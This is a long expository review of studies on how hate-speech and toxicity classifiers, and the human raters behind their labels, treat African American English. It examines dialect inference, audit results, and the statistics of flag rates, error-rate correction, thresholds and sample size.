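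Goyal and colleagues did not test the effect of dialect. They selected comments that mentioned a group, and people can mention African Americans in any variety of English. They acknowledge that comments on news sites are mostly discussions about a community, and suggest that later work use conversations within communities. The African American raters also did not necessarily speak AAE. It is quite possible that Black raters mark more attacks than other raters in news comments about Black Americans and fewer in tweets between Black friends, but this study measured only the news comments.

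### Telling raters who is speaking

Besides auditing classifiers on tweets, Sap and colleagues tested whether raters judge AAE differently when they know it is AAE. They chose 1,351 tweets from Davidson's and Founta's collections to cover different dialects and toxicity labels. They recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

The raters worked in three separate groups, each about three-quarters white. A control group of 110 saw only the tweet. A group of 143 also saw which dialect an automatic system had assigned to it, with instructions to treat dialect as a clue to the author's race. A third group of 81 saw the tweet and the author's likely race, such as Black. Every tweet got five ratings in each group. Raters said whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. Sap and colleagues scored "no" as 0, "maybe"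 as 0.5 and "yes" as 1.

For AAE tweets, the average rating of offensiveness to anyone was 0.55 in the control group and 0.44 with either the dialect note or the note about race. The share of plain "yes" answers fell from 42.5% to 33.1% with the dialect note and to 30.1% with the note about race. The average rating of offensiveness to the raters themselves fell less, from 0.33 to 0.25 with the note about race, and its drop with the dialect note was not statistically significant.

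Raters may misjudge AAE because they don't recognise it, and a label naming the dialect may have helped some of them understand the tweets better. Others may simply have followed a hint in the instructions. Raters in both groups read that certain words, including the n-word with an -a ending, are considered harmless in AAE or when Black people use them. The instructions about race also included worked examples, one of which marked a Black author's casual use of the n-word as not toxic. Sap and colleagues add that people may change their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

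The averages also combine harmless and hostile AAE tweets. The notes improved the labels if the whole drop came from harmless tweets, but they made some labels worse if raters also excused real abuse because they thought the author was Black. The victims of that abuse may well have been Black too.

A moderate change in raters' votes can produce a larger change in the majority label. Suppose each of five raters independently has a 42.5% chance of calling a tweet offensive. At least three of them will do so 36% of the time. If each rater's chance is 30.1%, that falls to 16%. Offensive votes drop by less than a third, but the number of tweets labeled offensive drops by more than half. The effect would be smaller for real tweets, because some offend nearly everybody and others nobody, but a dataset that stores only majority labels can still exaggerate differences between groups of raters.

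The experiment is good evidence that giving raters notes about context changes how offensive they find AAE. We can only guess whether the same notes would reduce identity hate labels, and by how much.

### Raters' beliefs

Goyal and colleagues asked raters about identity attacks but did not use AAE text, while the priming experiment used AAE but asked only about offensiveness. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to combining the two by asking raters how racist they found AAE posts. "Racist" is narrower than identity hate, and the researchers deliberately let raters use their own understanding of the word, but it is much closer to the identity hate label than "offensive" or "toxic" is.

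"Annotators with Attitudes" (Sap et al., 2022) reports two studies with American raters. In one, 641 people rated the same 15 posts: five in African American English (AAE), five that were prejudiced against Black people, and five that contained swearing but were neither in AAE nor prejudiced against Black people. In the other, 173 people each rated some of 571 posts. Six people rated each post: two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters.

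The raters also answered questions about their beliefs, including a set that measured what the researchers call racist beliefs, meaning denial of racial inequality or resentment of racial minorities. The table shows how scores on that scale were associated with ratings of each kind of text. The two columns come from different statistical methods, so only their signs are comparable.

| Posts | Rating | 641 raters, 15 posts (correlation) | 173 raters, 571 posts (regression coefficient) |
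|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Black | Offensive | −0.513 | −0.131 |
| Anti-Black | Racist | −0.574 | −0.185 |
| AAE | Offensive | Not significant | 0.133 (borderline) |
| AAE | Racist | 0.089 | Not significant |

In both studies, raters with more racist beliefs found anti-Black posts less offensive and less racist. In the larger group of raters, the correlation between racist beliefs and how racist people found the posts was strong (−0.574), so beliefs account for about a third of the variation in those ratings. If a company hired many raters with these beliefs, its identity hate label would miss a good deal of real hostility.

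For AAE, the result is much weaker. The correlation of 0.089 between racist beliefs and "racist" ratings accounts for less than 1% of the variation in those ratings, and the smaller group of raters showed no significant link between the two. That group instead showed a borderline link between racist beliefs and "offensive" ratings, which the larger group had not shown. The paper's summary merges the two ratings and reports that people with racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) repeats that wording. This is misleading for the identity hate label because the link with "racist" ratings appeared with five AAE posts but not with 270.

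Political views were a somewhat better predictor. In the study with 571 posts, conservative raters found AAE posts more offensive and more racist than liberal raters did. The difference was largest for AAE posts containing the n-word with an -a ending, which conservatives rated as considerably more racist than liberals did. In the other study, the link between conservatism and "racist" ratings of AAE was again small and borderline.

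Some raters called these posts racist even though the researchers had left out posts that combined AAE with anti-Black content. Sap and colleagues suggest that some people take AAE as a sign that the author is Black and regard any reference to race as racist. Others may react to the n-word itself, whoever uses it.

Among the five posts with swearing but no AAE, raters with traditional values found the posts more offensive, but no belief predicted whether raters called them racist. Raters can evidently distinguish rudeness from racism when a post's swear words are ordinary ones. The n-word makes this harder because it is both vulgar and a word for a group.

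In a pilot analysis, Sap and colleagues also compared Perspective's toxicity scores for the 571 posts with ratings from different groups of raters. For AAE posts, the scores followed "racist" ratings more closely when the raters believed there is one correct way to use English. The scores also followed white raters' judgements slightly more closely than Black raters', although that difference was borderline. The analysis compared a general toxicity score with ratings of racism, so it doesn't establish how Perspective's identity attack score would behave.

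The researchers expected Black and white raters to differ in how offensive they found AAE posts, but the difference was not significant. This does not rule out an error that all raters share, because correlations and group comparisons show only how raters differ from one another. If every rater, Black or white, judged AAE posts one point too harshly, all of these results would be the same. To detect such an error, a researcher would need ratings of the same message written in both dialects, which neither study collected.

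## Audits of tweets sorted by inferred dialect

Researchers need thousands of texts in each dialect to measure how a finished classifier scores AAE. Twitter has plenty of informal writing, but tweets aren't labeled by dialect. The main audits rely on a single statistical model to estimate each tweet's dialect from its words and its author's location. Their results depend heavily on which tweets that model classifies as AAE.

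### How the dialect model works

Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, built the model from an archive of 16 billion tweets sent in 2013. About 90 million had coordinates inside a US census blockgroup, a small area typically with 600 to 3,000 residents. To focus on casual conversation, the researchers dropped retweets, tweets with links or several hashtags, and all tweets by users with 1,000 or more followers. That left 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million people.

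For each tweet, Blodgett and colleagues looked up the percentages of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian residents in the blockgroup it was sent from, then averaged these over all of the author's tweets. Someone who sends half their tweets from a blockgroup that is 90% Black and half from one that is 50% Black gets a figure of 70%. They treat this figure as a rough guide to the author and the neighbourhood, not as the author's race.

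The model then links these percentages to words. It has four word lists, one per census group, and each list gives every word a probability. Nobody tells the model which words belong to which group. A fitting procedure passes over the whole collection 300 times, and on each pass it reassigns every word in every tweet to one of the lists. The chance that a word goes to list k is proportional to

(how common the word is on list k) × (n_k + 10 × π_k) / (n + 10)

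Here n is the number of other words in the tweet, n_k is how many of them are currently on list k, and π_k is group k's share of the author's neighbourhood. A tweet's AAE score is roughly the share of its words on the Black-aligned list, averaged over the last 50 passes.

Blodgett and colleagues chose the value of 10 in the formula, which gives the neighbourhood as much weight as ten words of text. The tweets they sampled averaged 9.4 words, so the neighbourhood counts about as much as the text of an average tweet.

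A ten-word tweet might contain "iont" (I don't), which is 931 times as likely on the Black-aligned list as on the others, and nine words equally common on all four lists. The formula gives this tweet a score of about 0.88 if the author's neighbourhood is 85% Black and about 0.26 if it is 10% Black. A tweet from the 85% Black neighbourhood with no distinctive words would score about 0.85.

The model can also score tweets that have no location. For these tweets, Blodgett and colleagues start from equal shares for the four groups and give this starting point very little weight, so the scores depend almost entirely on the words. Scores for Davidson's or Founta's tweets probably reflect vocabulary alone, while the scores released with Blodgett's own tweets also reflect geography.

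On average, the model does find AAE. Blodgett and colleagues checked 31 spellings that earlier studies had linked to AAE pronunciation, and 30 were more typical of the Black-aligned list. The exception was "brotha", which has spread into general use. Habitual "be" was about 12 times as common among users with mostly Black-aligned language as among those with mostly white-aligned language.

### What an 80% cut-off selects

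Auditors usually keep only tweets that score above 0.8 for one group. Ghimire's AAE set includes "I did not mean to say dat", which scored 0.96, and the word "Smh" (shaking my head), which scored 0.90. The white-aligned set includes "Roll Tide Roll!!! 2013 BCS National Champions", a cheer for a college football team. Neither set is a clean sample of a dialect. Blodgett and O'Connor (2017), in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, hesitate to call such sets "AAE" and "SAE" because the model only learns which words are associated with which neighbourhoods.

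A high cut-off also favours short tweets. Those with AAE scores above 0.9 average 7.1 words, and Blodgett and O'Connor report that 41.7% of Black-aligned tweets have five words or fewer. In a tweet that short, one swear word is at least a fifth of the text. The three grammatical constructions that Blodgett and colleagues counted, including habitual "be", are most frequent in tweets scoring between 0.7 and 0.8, just below the usual cut-off. The audited tweets therefore have somewhat less AAE grammar than those just below the cut-off, and differ from other tweets more in vocabulary and spelling.

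Some auditors sort users instead of tweets. They average the dialect scores of each person's tweets, keep people whose average is at least 0.8, and use all of their tweets. This includes plainer tweets, such as birthday wishes, and excludes people who often switch between dialects. Sorting individual tweets selects the most distinctive messages, whoever wrote them, so it should produce a larger gap between dialects if distinctive words raise the hate score.

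Both methods have a circularity problem. The n-word with an -a ending appears 15 times as often in Black-aligned users' tweets as in white-aligned users' tweets. It therefore helps the dialect model identify AAE, but it may also raise the hate score. Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, warn that the model may rely on the same cues as the raters who labelled the training data.

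Davidson and Bhattacharya grouped about 75,000 of Founta's tweets into 30 topics and found one, mostly swear words and the n-word, that was strongly associated with AAE. This topic accounted for more than half of the text in tweets that raters had labelled abusive or hateful and that had an AAE score around 0.8. Many of the topic's most typical tweets did not seem abusive to Davidson and Bhattacharya, but one was a racist imitation of AAE. A model based only on words cannot distinguish parody from real AAE, so some anti-Black tweets may well end up in the AAE sets.

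### Three audits

The largest set of comparisons comes from Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*. They trained a logistic regression classifier on each of five collections of labelled tweets. Each classifier gives a weight to every word and to phrases of up to three words. They then applied all five to 1.1 million tweets by Black-aligned users and 14.5 million by white-aligned users.

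In their first experiment, they drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets from each group and averaged the share of tweets that each classifier assigned to each class. With a million draws per group, even tiny differences are statistically significant, so the size of a difference matters more than its p-value.

In addition to running the priming experiment, Sap and colleagues trained neural networks on the Davidson and Founta tweet datasets and tested them on held-out tweets. Because raters had already labelled those tweets, the researchers could compute false positive rates for each dialect. Ghimire ran the unmodified toxic-bert on 10,000 tweets per dialect.

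The table has only hate and racism classes. The last three columns give AAE, white-aligned English, and the first divided by the second.

| Audit | Class and training data | Measure | AAE | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | Hate, Davidson's tweets | Flag rate | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.57 |
| Davidson and colleagues | Hateful, Founta's tweets | Flag rate | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.81 |
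| Davidson and colleagues | Racism, Waseem and Hovy's tweets | Flag rate | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.51 |
| Davidson and colleagues | Racism, a later Waseem collection | Flag rate | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.00 |
| Sap and colleagues | Hate, Davidson's tweets | False positive rate | 0.8% | 3.8% | 0.21 |
| Sap and colleagues | Hateful, Founta's tweets | False positive rate | 1.7% | 0.8% | 2.1 |
| Ghimire | Identity hate, Wikipedia comments | Average score | 0.0458 | 0.0052 | 8.7 |

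Davidson and colleagues calculated their ratios before rounding, which is why 0.1% and 0.3% give 0.51.

Four of the seven comparisons show a higher figure for AAE, two show a higher one for white-aligned English, and one shows no difference. Sexism is also hostility towards a group, and the classifiers for both Waseem collections gave that label to Black-aligned tweets nearly twice as often as to white-aligned ones. The fifth collection has a label for harassment but none for hate.

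The audits also rest on different assumptions about how much hate the tweets contain. Davidson and colleagues expected more racism in white-aligned tweets because African Americans are often its targets. Sap and colleagues assumed that tweets in the two dialects are equally toxic on average. Ghimire's analysis of false positives, which covers only general toxicity, assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, though Ghimire acknowledges that some may not have been. None of the three audits had people check the general tweets for hate.

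Sap and colleagues' false positive rates measure how often the classifier flagged tweets that human raters did not. If raters called a friendly AAE greeting hateful and the classifier did too, the classifier's label counts as correct. The rates therefore miss errors the classifier shares with the raters, even though they look like the firmest evidence because they compare the classifier with human labels.

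The rates of 0.8% and 3.8% are also based on small numbers of tweets. Sap and colleagues tested on 15% of Davidson's tweets. *Analyzing Hate Speech Data along Racial, Gender and Intersectional Axes* (Maronikolakis, Baader and Schütze, 2022) used a looser dialect cut-off of 0.5 and counted 8,099 AAE and 3,534 white-aligned tweets in the whole collection. If the test set included 15% of each group, those rates would come from roughly 10 AAE tweets and 20 white-aligned ones.

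### Taking the 8.8 apart

Ghimire's figure of 8.8 is a ratio of average scores, though the averages in the paper give 8.7. The paper concludes that the classifier scores AAE as 8.8 times "more likely to contain" identity hate, which does not follow from a ratio of averages.

The claim would follow if each score were the probability that a tweet is identity hate, because the average score would then be the expected share of hateful tweets. But toxic-bert was trained on Wikipedia comments, and the audit includes no evidence that its scores work as probabilities on tweets. The claim's wording is also hard to reconcile with the assumption that all the tweets were harmless, which means neither set contains any identity hate.

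A ratio of averages also doesn't determine how many tweets a website would flag. If every AAE tweet scored 0.0458, the average would be 0.0458, and a website that flagged tweets scoring above 0.7 would flag none of them. The average would be about the same if 5% of the tweets scored 0.8 and the rest about 0.006, but the website would then flag 5%.

The group with the higher average score could even be flagged less often. If every AAE tweet scored 0.0458, while one white-aligned tweet in 200 scored 0.9 and the rest scored close to zero, the averages would be about the same as Ghimire's, but the only tweets flagged would be white-aligned.

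Since no score is below zero, the share of tweets scoring above a threshold can't exceed the average score divided by that threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, toxic-bert could have flagged at most 6.5% of the AAE tweets and 0.7% of the white-aligned ones for identity hate.

The AAE average seems more likely to come from a minority of high scores. Ghimire plotted the spread of scores only for general toxicity. Most AAE tweets scored low on that label, with a median around 0.05, but a minority with high scores pulled the average up to 0.28. If identity hate scores follow the same pattern, the 8.7 figure may depend mostly on a few hundred tweets, quite possibly ones containing the n-word. Publishing the flag rates at a few thresholds would settle this.

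The ratio also makes the identity hate gap look larger than the other gaps. The table gives Ghimire's averages for all six labels, with the ratio and difference calculated from them.

| Label | AAE | White-aligned | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.279 | 0.148 | 1.9 | 0.131 |
| Obscene | 0.186 | 0.077 | 2.4 | 0.109 |
| Insult | 0.117 | 0.043 | 2.7 | 0.074 |
| Identity hate | 0.046 | 0.005 | 8.7 | 0.041 |
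| Severe toxicity | 0.031 | 0.008 | 3.6 | 0.022 |
| Threat | 0.008 | 0.006 | 1.3 | 0.002 |

Identity hate has by far the largest ratio but only the fourth-largest difference, about a third of the difference for toxicity. The ratio is high mainly because the white-aligned average is so close to zero, which also makes the ratio sensitive to small changes in the scores. Adding 0.005 to every identity hate score in both sets would cut the ratio from 8.7 to 5.0 without changing the difference. The same addition would barely change the toxicity ratio.

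Both measures are valid. A ratio better shows whether one group bears a disproportionate share of a label's scores, while a difference better shows how much the label adds to typical users' scores. The 8.7 figure has no practical effect on a website that deletes posts based on the toxicity score alone. If a website bans users for identity hate, the figure is a reason to test the label at the threshold that website uses.

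### Why the direction changes

Much of the disagreement starts with the training labels. Maronikolakis and colleagues worked out how often raters had called tweets hateful in each inferred dialect:

| Collection | AAE | White-aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's tweets | 4.0% | 7.5% |
| Founta's tweets | 17.6% | 4.9% |
| HateXplain (posts from Twitter and Gab) | 15.3% | 35.0% |

Maronikolakis and colleagues conclude that raters disproportionately label AAE as hateful and offensive, but for the hateful label their figures support this in only one of the three collections. Sap and colleagues' false positive rates differ by dialect in the same direction as the labels. The classifier trained on Davidson's tweets wrongly labels white-aligned English as hate more often than AAE, and the one trained on Founta's tweets wrongly labels AAE as hate more often.

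The way researchers collected the tweets explains part of this. AAE tweets often got into Davidson's collection because they contained listed words such as the b-word and the n-word with an -a ending, and raters called 93% of these tweets offensive. Each tweet could have only one label, so the classifier learned to put AAE in the offensive class rather than the hate class. It wrongly labeled as offensive 46.3% of the AAE test tweets that raters had not called offensive, compared with 9.0% of such tweets in white-aligned English. HateXplain differs because it draws partly on Gab, which is known for hosting far-right groups.

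In Founta's dataset, most of which came from a random sample of tweets, the correlation between the hateful label and a tweet's AAE score is 0.141. Sap and colleagues found that it drops to 0.047 without the tweets that contain the n-word with an -a ending. No other word made nearly as much difference to any of the correlations they checked.

Toxic-bert's labels overlap, which may be one reason Ghimire's gap is so large, but the training comments and the test tweets also differ.

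The choice of test tweets can reverse the result even for a single classifier. Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on Davidson's data and ran it on Blodgett's general tweets, where the average probability of hate was about 3.2% for AAE and 2.2% for white-aligned English. But on the tweets held back from training, white-aligned English had the higher false positive rate.

A likely explanation is that all the held-out tweets contain a listed term, so the classifier mainly has to separate hate from offence, and it tends to label AAE tweets offensive. Few general tweets contain a listed term, but AAE tweets do more often. This would also fit Davidson and colleagues' ratio of 2.57, which comes from general tweets.

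Sap and colleagues also ran a test without the dialect model. They used 5.4 million tweets by survey participants who had reported their own race, including 374 African Americans and 3,184 white people. The average probability of hate was about 2.9% for African American authors and 2.3% for white authors. The gap has the same direction as on Blodgett's tweets but is smaller, as expected, because many African Americans don't tweet in AAE. Although race is not the same as dialect, this is the best available check that the dialect model did not create the whole gap on Blodgett's tweets.

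The racism classes depend on what counted as racism in the training data. Most of the racist tweets in Waseem and Hovy's collection are anti-Muslim, and according to Sap and colleagues one account wrote 99% of them. Davidson and colleagues found the n-word, in either spelling, in at most 14 tweets across the two Waseem collections. A classifier that weighs individual words could hardly have learned to link it to racism, so the ratio of 0.51 is weak evidence that such classifiers treat AAE fairly.

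*Hate speech detection and racial bias mitigation in social media* repeats the comparison with BERT, a language model pretrained on Wikipedia and a large set of books, and gets the opposite result. After training on the two Waseem collections combined, BERT gave Black-aligned tweets an average racism probability of 4.9%, against 0.5% for white-aligned tweets, a ratio of 10.6. BERT may have applied what it learned about one kind of racism to words associated with Black people, but the paper does not test this.

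These are average probabilities, not flag rates, so the 10.6 has the same weakness as Ghimire's 8.8. The same paper found a ratio of 2.2 for the hate class in Davidson's data, close to the 2.57 from logistic regression. The choice of classifier evidently mattered much more for the racism class than for the hate class.

These classifiers are also bad at recognising hate. In Davidson and colleagues' 2019 tests, hate-class precision was 0.32 for the classifier trained on Davidson's tweets and 0.33 for the one trained on Founta's. About two in three tweets they labelled as hate belonged to another class, even though the test tweets came from the same collections as the training tweets.

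Precision is probably lower on general tweets, where hate is rarer. The classifier trained on Founta's data labelled 11.1% of Black-aligned and 6.1% of white-aligned tweets as hate. Even if 3% of the tweets in each group were hateful and the classifier caught every one, 73% of its hate labels for Black-aligned tweets and 51% of those for white-aligned tweets would be wrong. These audits therefore mostly compare how often a classifier wrongly labels each group's tweets as hate, and those errors depend on which words happened to accompany hate in the training data.

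### Newer classifiers and guard models

Most later studies don't test an identity hate label on tweets. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) found that tweets in AAE were more often classified as toxic, but this result is for general toxicity. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) is closer to the identity hate label. It tests whether language models classify a text differently as hate speech or not when the text gains a marker of the speaker's ethnicity, such as a phrase typical of African American or Indian English. The classification changed more often for harmless texts than for hateful ones, which suggests that the markers cause more false alarms than missed hate.

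Guard models may behave differently from the older classifiers. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* tests how well several systems separate implicit hate, which attacks a group without using slurs, from harmless text. On the English cases, a conventional classifier scored 0.52, where 0.5 is chance, and the guard model PolyGuard scored 0.87. The paper compares languages rather than American dialects, but a system that relies less on individual words might also flag the n-word less often.

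In *Not Safe for All*, the most recent of these dialect audits, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) studied filters that check requests to image generators and found errors in both directions. They had a language model rewrite 4,616 prompts in five dialects, including AAE, and compared how each filter handled the versions. NSFW-T, a small open classifier, flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard American English and 32.4% of the same prompts in AAE.

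OpenAI's moderation model had a different problem, catching 30.0% of the harmful prompts in standard American English but only 26.9% in AAE. Most of the prompts had nothing to do with identity hate, and the AAE was machine-written, so it may differ from what people tweet. Still, a website that replaces Perspective with OpenAI's model should check whether the model misses abuse written in AAE and whether it flags harmless posts.

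## What a difference in flag rates can establish

A classifier can flag one dialect more often because people write more hate in it, because the classifier makes more mistakes on it, or for both reasons. The flag rate combines the two, and scoring more texts does not separate them.

### What goes into a flag rate

Suppose 50 of 10,000 texts are hateful under some stated definition, so the prevalence is 0.5%. A classifier catches 70% of the hateful texts and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It therefore flags 35 hateful texts and 199 harmless ones, 234 in all, for a flag rate of 2.34%. In general:

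flag rate = (catch rate × prevalence) + (false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

The catch rate, also called sensitivity or recall, is the share of hateful texts that the classifier flags. The formula holds for any classifier, because every flagged text is either hateful or not.

When hate is rare, the false positive rate usually affects the flag rate most. In this example, catching every hateful text would raise the flag rate only from 2.34% to 2.49%, while halving the false positive rate would lower the flag rate to about 1.3%.

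An audit of unlabelled texts measures only the left side of the formula. The right side has three unknowns for each group, so comparing two groups gives two equations with six unknowns.

### Two explanations for the same gap

Suppose a classifier flags 2.34% of texts from group A and 0.55% of texts from group B, a ratio of 4.3. The table gives two sets of hidden values that fit these rates, with group B's values the same in both. Under the false-alarm explanation, both groups write the same small amount of hate, and the classifier raises ten times as many false alarms on group A. Under the prevalence explanation, the classifier has the same error rates for both groups, and group A writes about six times as much hate.

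| | Group A, false-alarm explanation | Group A, prevalence explanation | Group B, both explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.5% | 3.1% | 0.5% |
| Catch rate | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Flag rate | 2.34% | 2.34% | 0.55% |
| Hateful texts among those flagged, per 10,000 | 35 of 234 | 215 of 234 | 35 of 55 |
| Precision | 15% | 92% | 64% |

If the false-alarm explanation is right, a website that deletes flagged posts removes 199 harmless posts for every 10,000 that group A writes, compared with 20 for group B. If the prevalence explanation is right, it removes about 20 harmless posts per 10,000 from each group. Both explanations would produce the same flag rates, so measuring those rates on more texts, even ten million per group, would not show which is right.

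Reading a sample of the flagged texts would show which explanation is right. Out of 100 flagged texts chosen at random from group A, about 15 would be hateful under the false-alarm explanation and about 92 under the prevalence explanation. Chance would shift the first number by only about 7 in either direction and the second by about 5. The readers need to understand the group's dialect, though, or they may make the same mistakes as the classifier.

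Precision also gives a good estimate of the false positive rate. If the classifier flags 2.34% of group A's texts and 85% of those flags are wrong, it has wrongly flagged 1.99% of the group's texts. Nearly all texts are harmless, so the false positive rate is almost the same.

Precision does not measure how much hate the classifier missed. The 35 correct flags are consistent with a prevalence of 0.5% and a catch rate of 70%, but also with a prevalence of 1% and a catch rate of 35%. To tell these apart, someone would have to read many unflagged texts, because at a prevalence of 0.5% only about one in 650 of group A's unflagged texts would be hateful.

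A difference in catch rates is a third possible explanation, but it can't produce a gap this large when hate is rare. If both groups had a prevalence of 0.5% and a false positive rate of 0.2%, catching every hateful text in group A would bring its flag rate to only 0.7%.

The same problem affects any study that treats a classifier's output as fact. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) gives an example with Perspective and Civil Comments. It examines how toxicity depends on whether a comment discloses an identity and on how many likes it gets. Perspective's errors produced a false relationship in the results.

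### Correcting a flag rate for known errors

Medical researchers have long had this problem with screening tests. Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave a correction. Rearranging the flag rate formula produces it:

prevalence = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (catch rate − false positive rate)

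If the false-alarm explanation is true, correcting with group A's own error rates gives (2.34 − 2.0) / (70 − 2.0), the correct 0.5%. Using group B's error rates instead gives (2.34 − 0.2) / (70 − 0.2), or 3.1%, which is six times too high but looks plausible. A researcher who measured the classifier's errors on white-aligned English and applied them to AAE could therefore mistake false alarms for evidence that AAE speakers write more hate.

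The opposite mistake is easier to notice, because applying group A's error rates to group B gives an impossible prevalence of −2.1%. At least one of those error rates must therefore be wrong for group B.

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that the error rates must be transportable, meaning that they also hold for the people or texts under study. If the rates differ between groups, researchers need separate estimates for each group. Even within one dialect, a classifier's error rates on tweets that all contain a listed slur probably don't hold for ordinary tweets.

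Even with suitable error rates, the corrected figure can be very imprecise. Edwards and colleagues apply the method to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The correction lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a prevalence anywhere from almost zero to nearly 10%. About four-fifths of the variance arises because the false positive rate was estimated from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

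Identity hate is even rarer. Suppose researchers measure group A's flag rate on 10,000 texts and its false positive rate on a separate 10,000 harmless texts. If the true prevalence were 0.5%, Edwards and colleagues' variance formula would give a 95% interval of about −0.1% to 1.1%. Reading 10,000 random texts and counting the hateful ones would give an interval of about 0.4% to 0.6% without the classifier. The correction is worthwhile mainly when someone has already measured the error rates on similar texts, which is seldom the case for AAE.

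### Dialect errors, thresholds and retraining

The formula assumes that each text is in the right group. In the tweet audits, a statistical model assigns tweets to dialect groups, and the survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) calls recognising dialect from writing "tricky and contended". Researchers also use the same model in different ways. The usual cut-off is a probability of 0.8, but *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) sometimes assigns each tweet to its most probable dialect, which brings in tweets whose dialect is far less distinctive.

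Random errors in sorting texts by dialect make the measured gap in flag rates smaller than the true one. If a fifth of the texts in each set belonged to the other group, true flag rates of 2.34% and 0.55% would be measured as about 1.98% and 0.91%, and the ratio would fall from 4.3 to 2.2.

If the dialect model's errors are tied to particular words, they can make flag rates differ between dialects when the true rates are equal. Suppose there are 10,000 texts in each dialect, and the classifier flags only the 100 in each set that contain a certain word. The true flag rate is then 1% in both. If the dialect model wrongly moves 50 of the white-aligned texts with that word into the AAE set because the word is more common in AAE, the flag rate becomes about 1.5% for the AAE set and 0.5% for the white-aligned set. Misclassifying 50 of 20,000 texts has made one rate about three times the other.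 Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their 2019 results may partly reflect this kind of overlap between the words that signal abuse and the words that signal dialect.

The choice of threshold can also make a gap appear or disappear. Suppose 180 of group A's 199 false positives are friendly greetings that score 0.75, and all the other flagged texts in both groups score above 0.8. At a threshold of 0.7, the classifier flags 234 texts from group A and 55 from group B. At 0.8, it flags 54 from group A and 55 from group B. The gap an audit finds at one threshold may therefore differ from the gap on a website that uses another. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers often turned Perspective's scores into yes or no labels at ad hoc thresholds such as 0.7, and often didn't report which threshold they used.

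Unannounced retraining changes a classifier's error rates. The rescoring that Hartmann and colleagues cite moved about 10,000 texts in a test set from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 the other way, cutting the number labelled toxic by 49%. It also changed the ranking of 37 language models in a well-known benchmark. These results are for general toxicity, and the effect on identity attack scores could have been smaller or larger.

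If an auditor scored AAE texts before a model update and white-aligned texts after it, the gap would combine the effect of dialect with the effect of the update. Scoring both sets on the same day avoids this, but the result still applies only to the version tested. A precision figure from an older version may also be out of date. Once Perspective closes, nobody will be able to repeat an audit on texts whose scores have not been saved.

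### Small numbers of flagged texts

Identity hate flags are rare, so a comparison of thousands of texts can depend on a few dozen flagged texts. With 10,000 texts per group, the ratio of 4.3 has a 95% confidence interval of about 3.2 to 5.7. With 1,000 per group, group A would have about 23 flags and group B would have 5 or 6, and the interval would widen to about 1.7 to 10.7.

The smaller number of flags accounts for most of this uncertainty. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is roughly √(1/a + 1/b), where a and b are the numbers of flags in the two groups. With 234 and 55 flags, the 55 contribute about four-fifths of the variance, so adding more texts from group A would reduce the uncertainty only slightly.

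These intervals also assume that the texts are independent. If one user wrote 40 of the flagged tweets, the intervals are too narrow. They account only for chance in which texts were selected, so they are the same whether false alarms or prevalence explain the difference.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes another small-sample problem, which affects studies that report the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups. This gap cannot be negative, so chance alone makes it positive on average. If a classifier's true error rate is 10% for each of two groups, and researchers test 100 cases from each, the average gap is 3.4 percentage points. With ten such groups, it is 9.2 points.

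Researchers usually put an interval around such a gap with the bootstrap, which redraws the sample many times and recalculates the gap each time. In the paper's simulations with ten groups, the interval should have included the true gap in 95% of runs. It never did when the true gap was zero, and it did in only 64–76% of runs when the true gap was 10 points. The paper recommends comparing the observed gap with the gaps that arise when results are randomly shuffled between groups, so that group membership makes no difference.

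An auditor who decides in advance to subtract the white-aligned rate from the AAE rate avoids this bias, because chance errors in the two directions cancel on average. The bias returns if the auditor tests several dialects or labels and then emphasizes the largest gap.

Detecting a difference in error rates can take a lot of data. According to the same simulations, if one group has an error rate of 20% and the others have 10%, researchers need about 200 cases per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If that group's rate is 15%, they need about 800 per group.

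### How common identity hate is

The best recent evidence on prevalence comes from *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), which sampled 540,000 tweets from a complete record of one day on Twitter in September 2022. Three native speakers judged each tweet under Twitter's hateful conduct policy. In the random samples, an average of 0.29% of tweets were hateful across eight languages. The English figure was 58 of 30,000 (0.19%), and in a separate sample from users who gave a US location it was 52 of 30,000 (0.17%).

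At that prevalence, classifiers have very low precision. No threshold gave both high precision and a high catch rate in any language. On the English tweets, Perspective's identity attack score did best among the classifiers compared, with an average precision of 0.11. This measure averages precision over the range of possible thresholds, so a perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one about 0.002. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 caught much of the hate, but with very low precision. Newer language models may do better.

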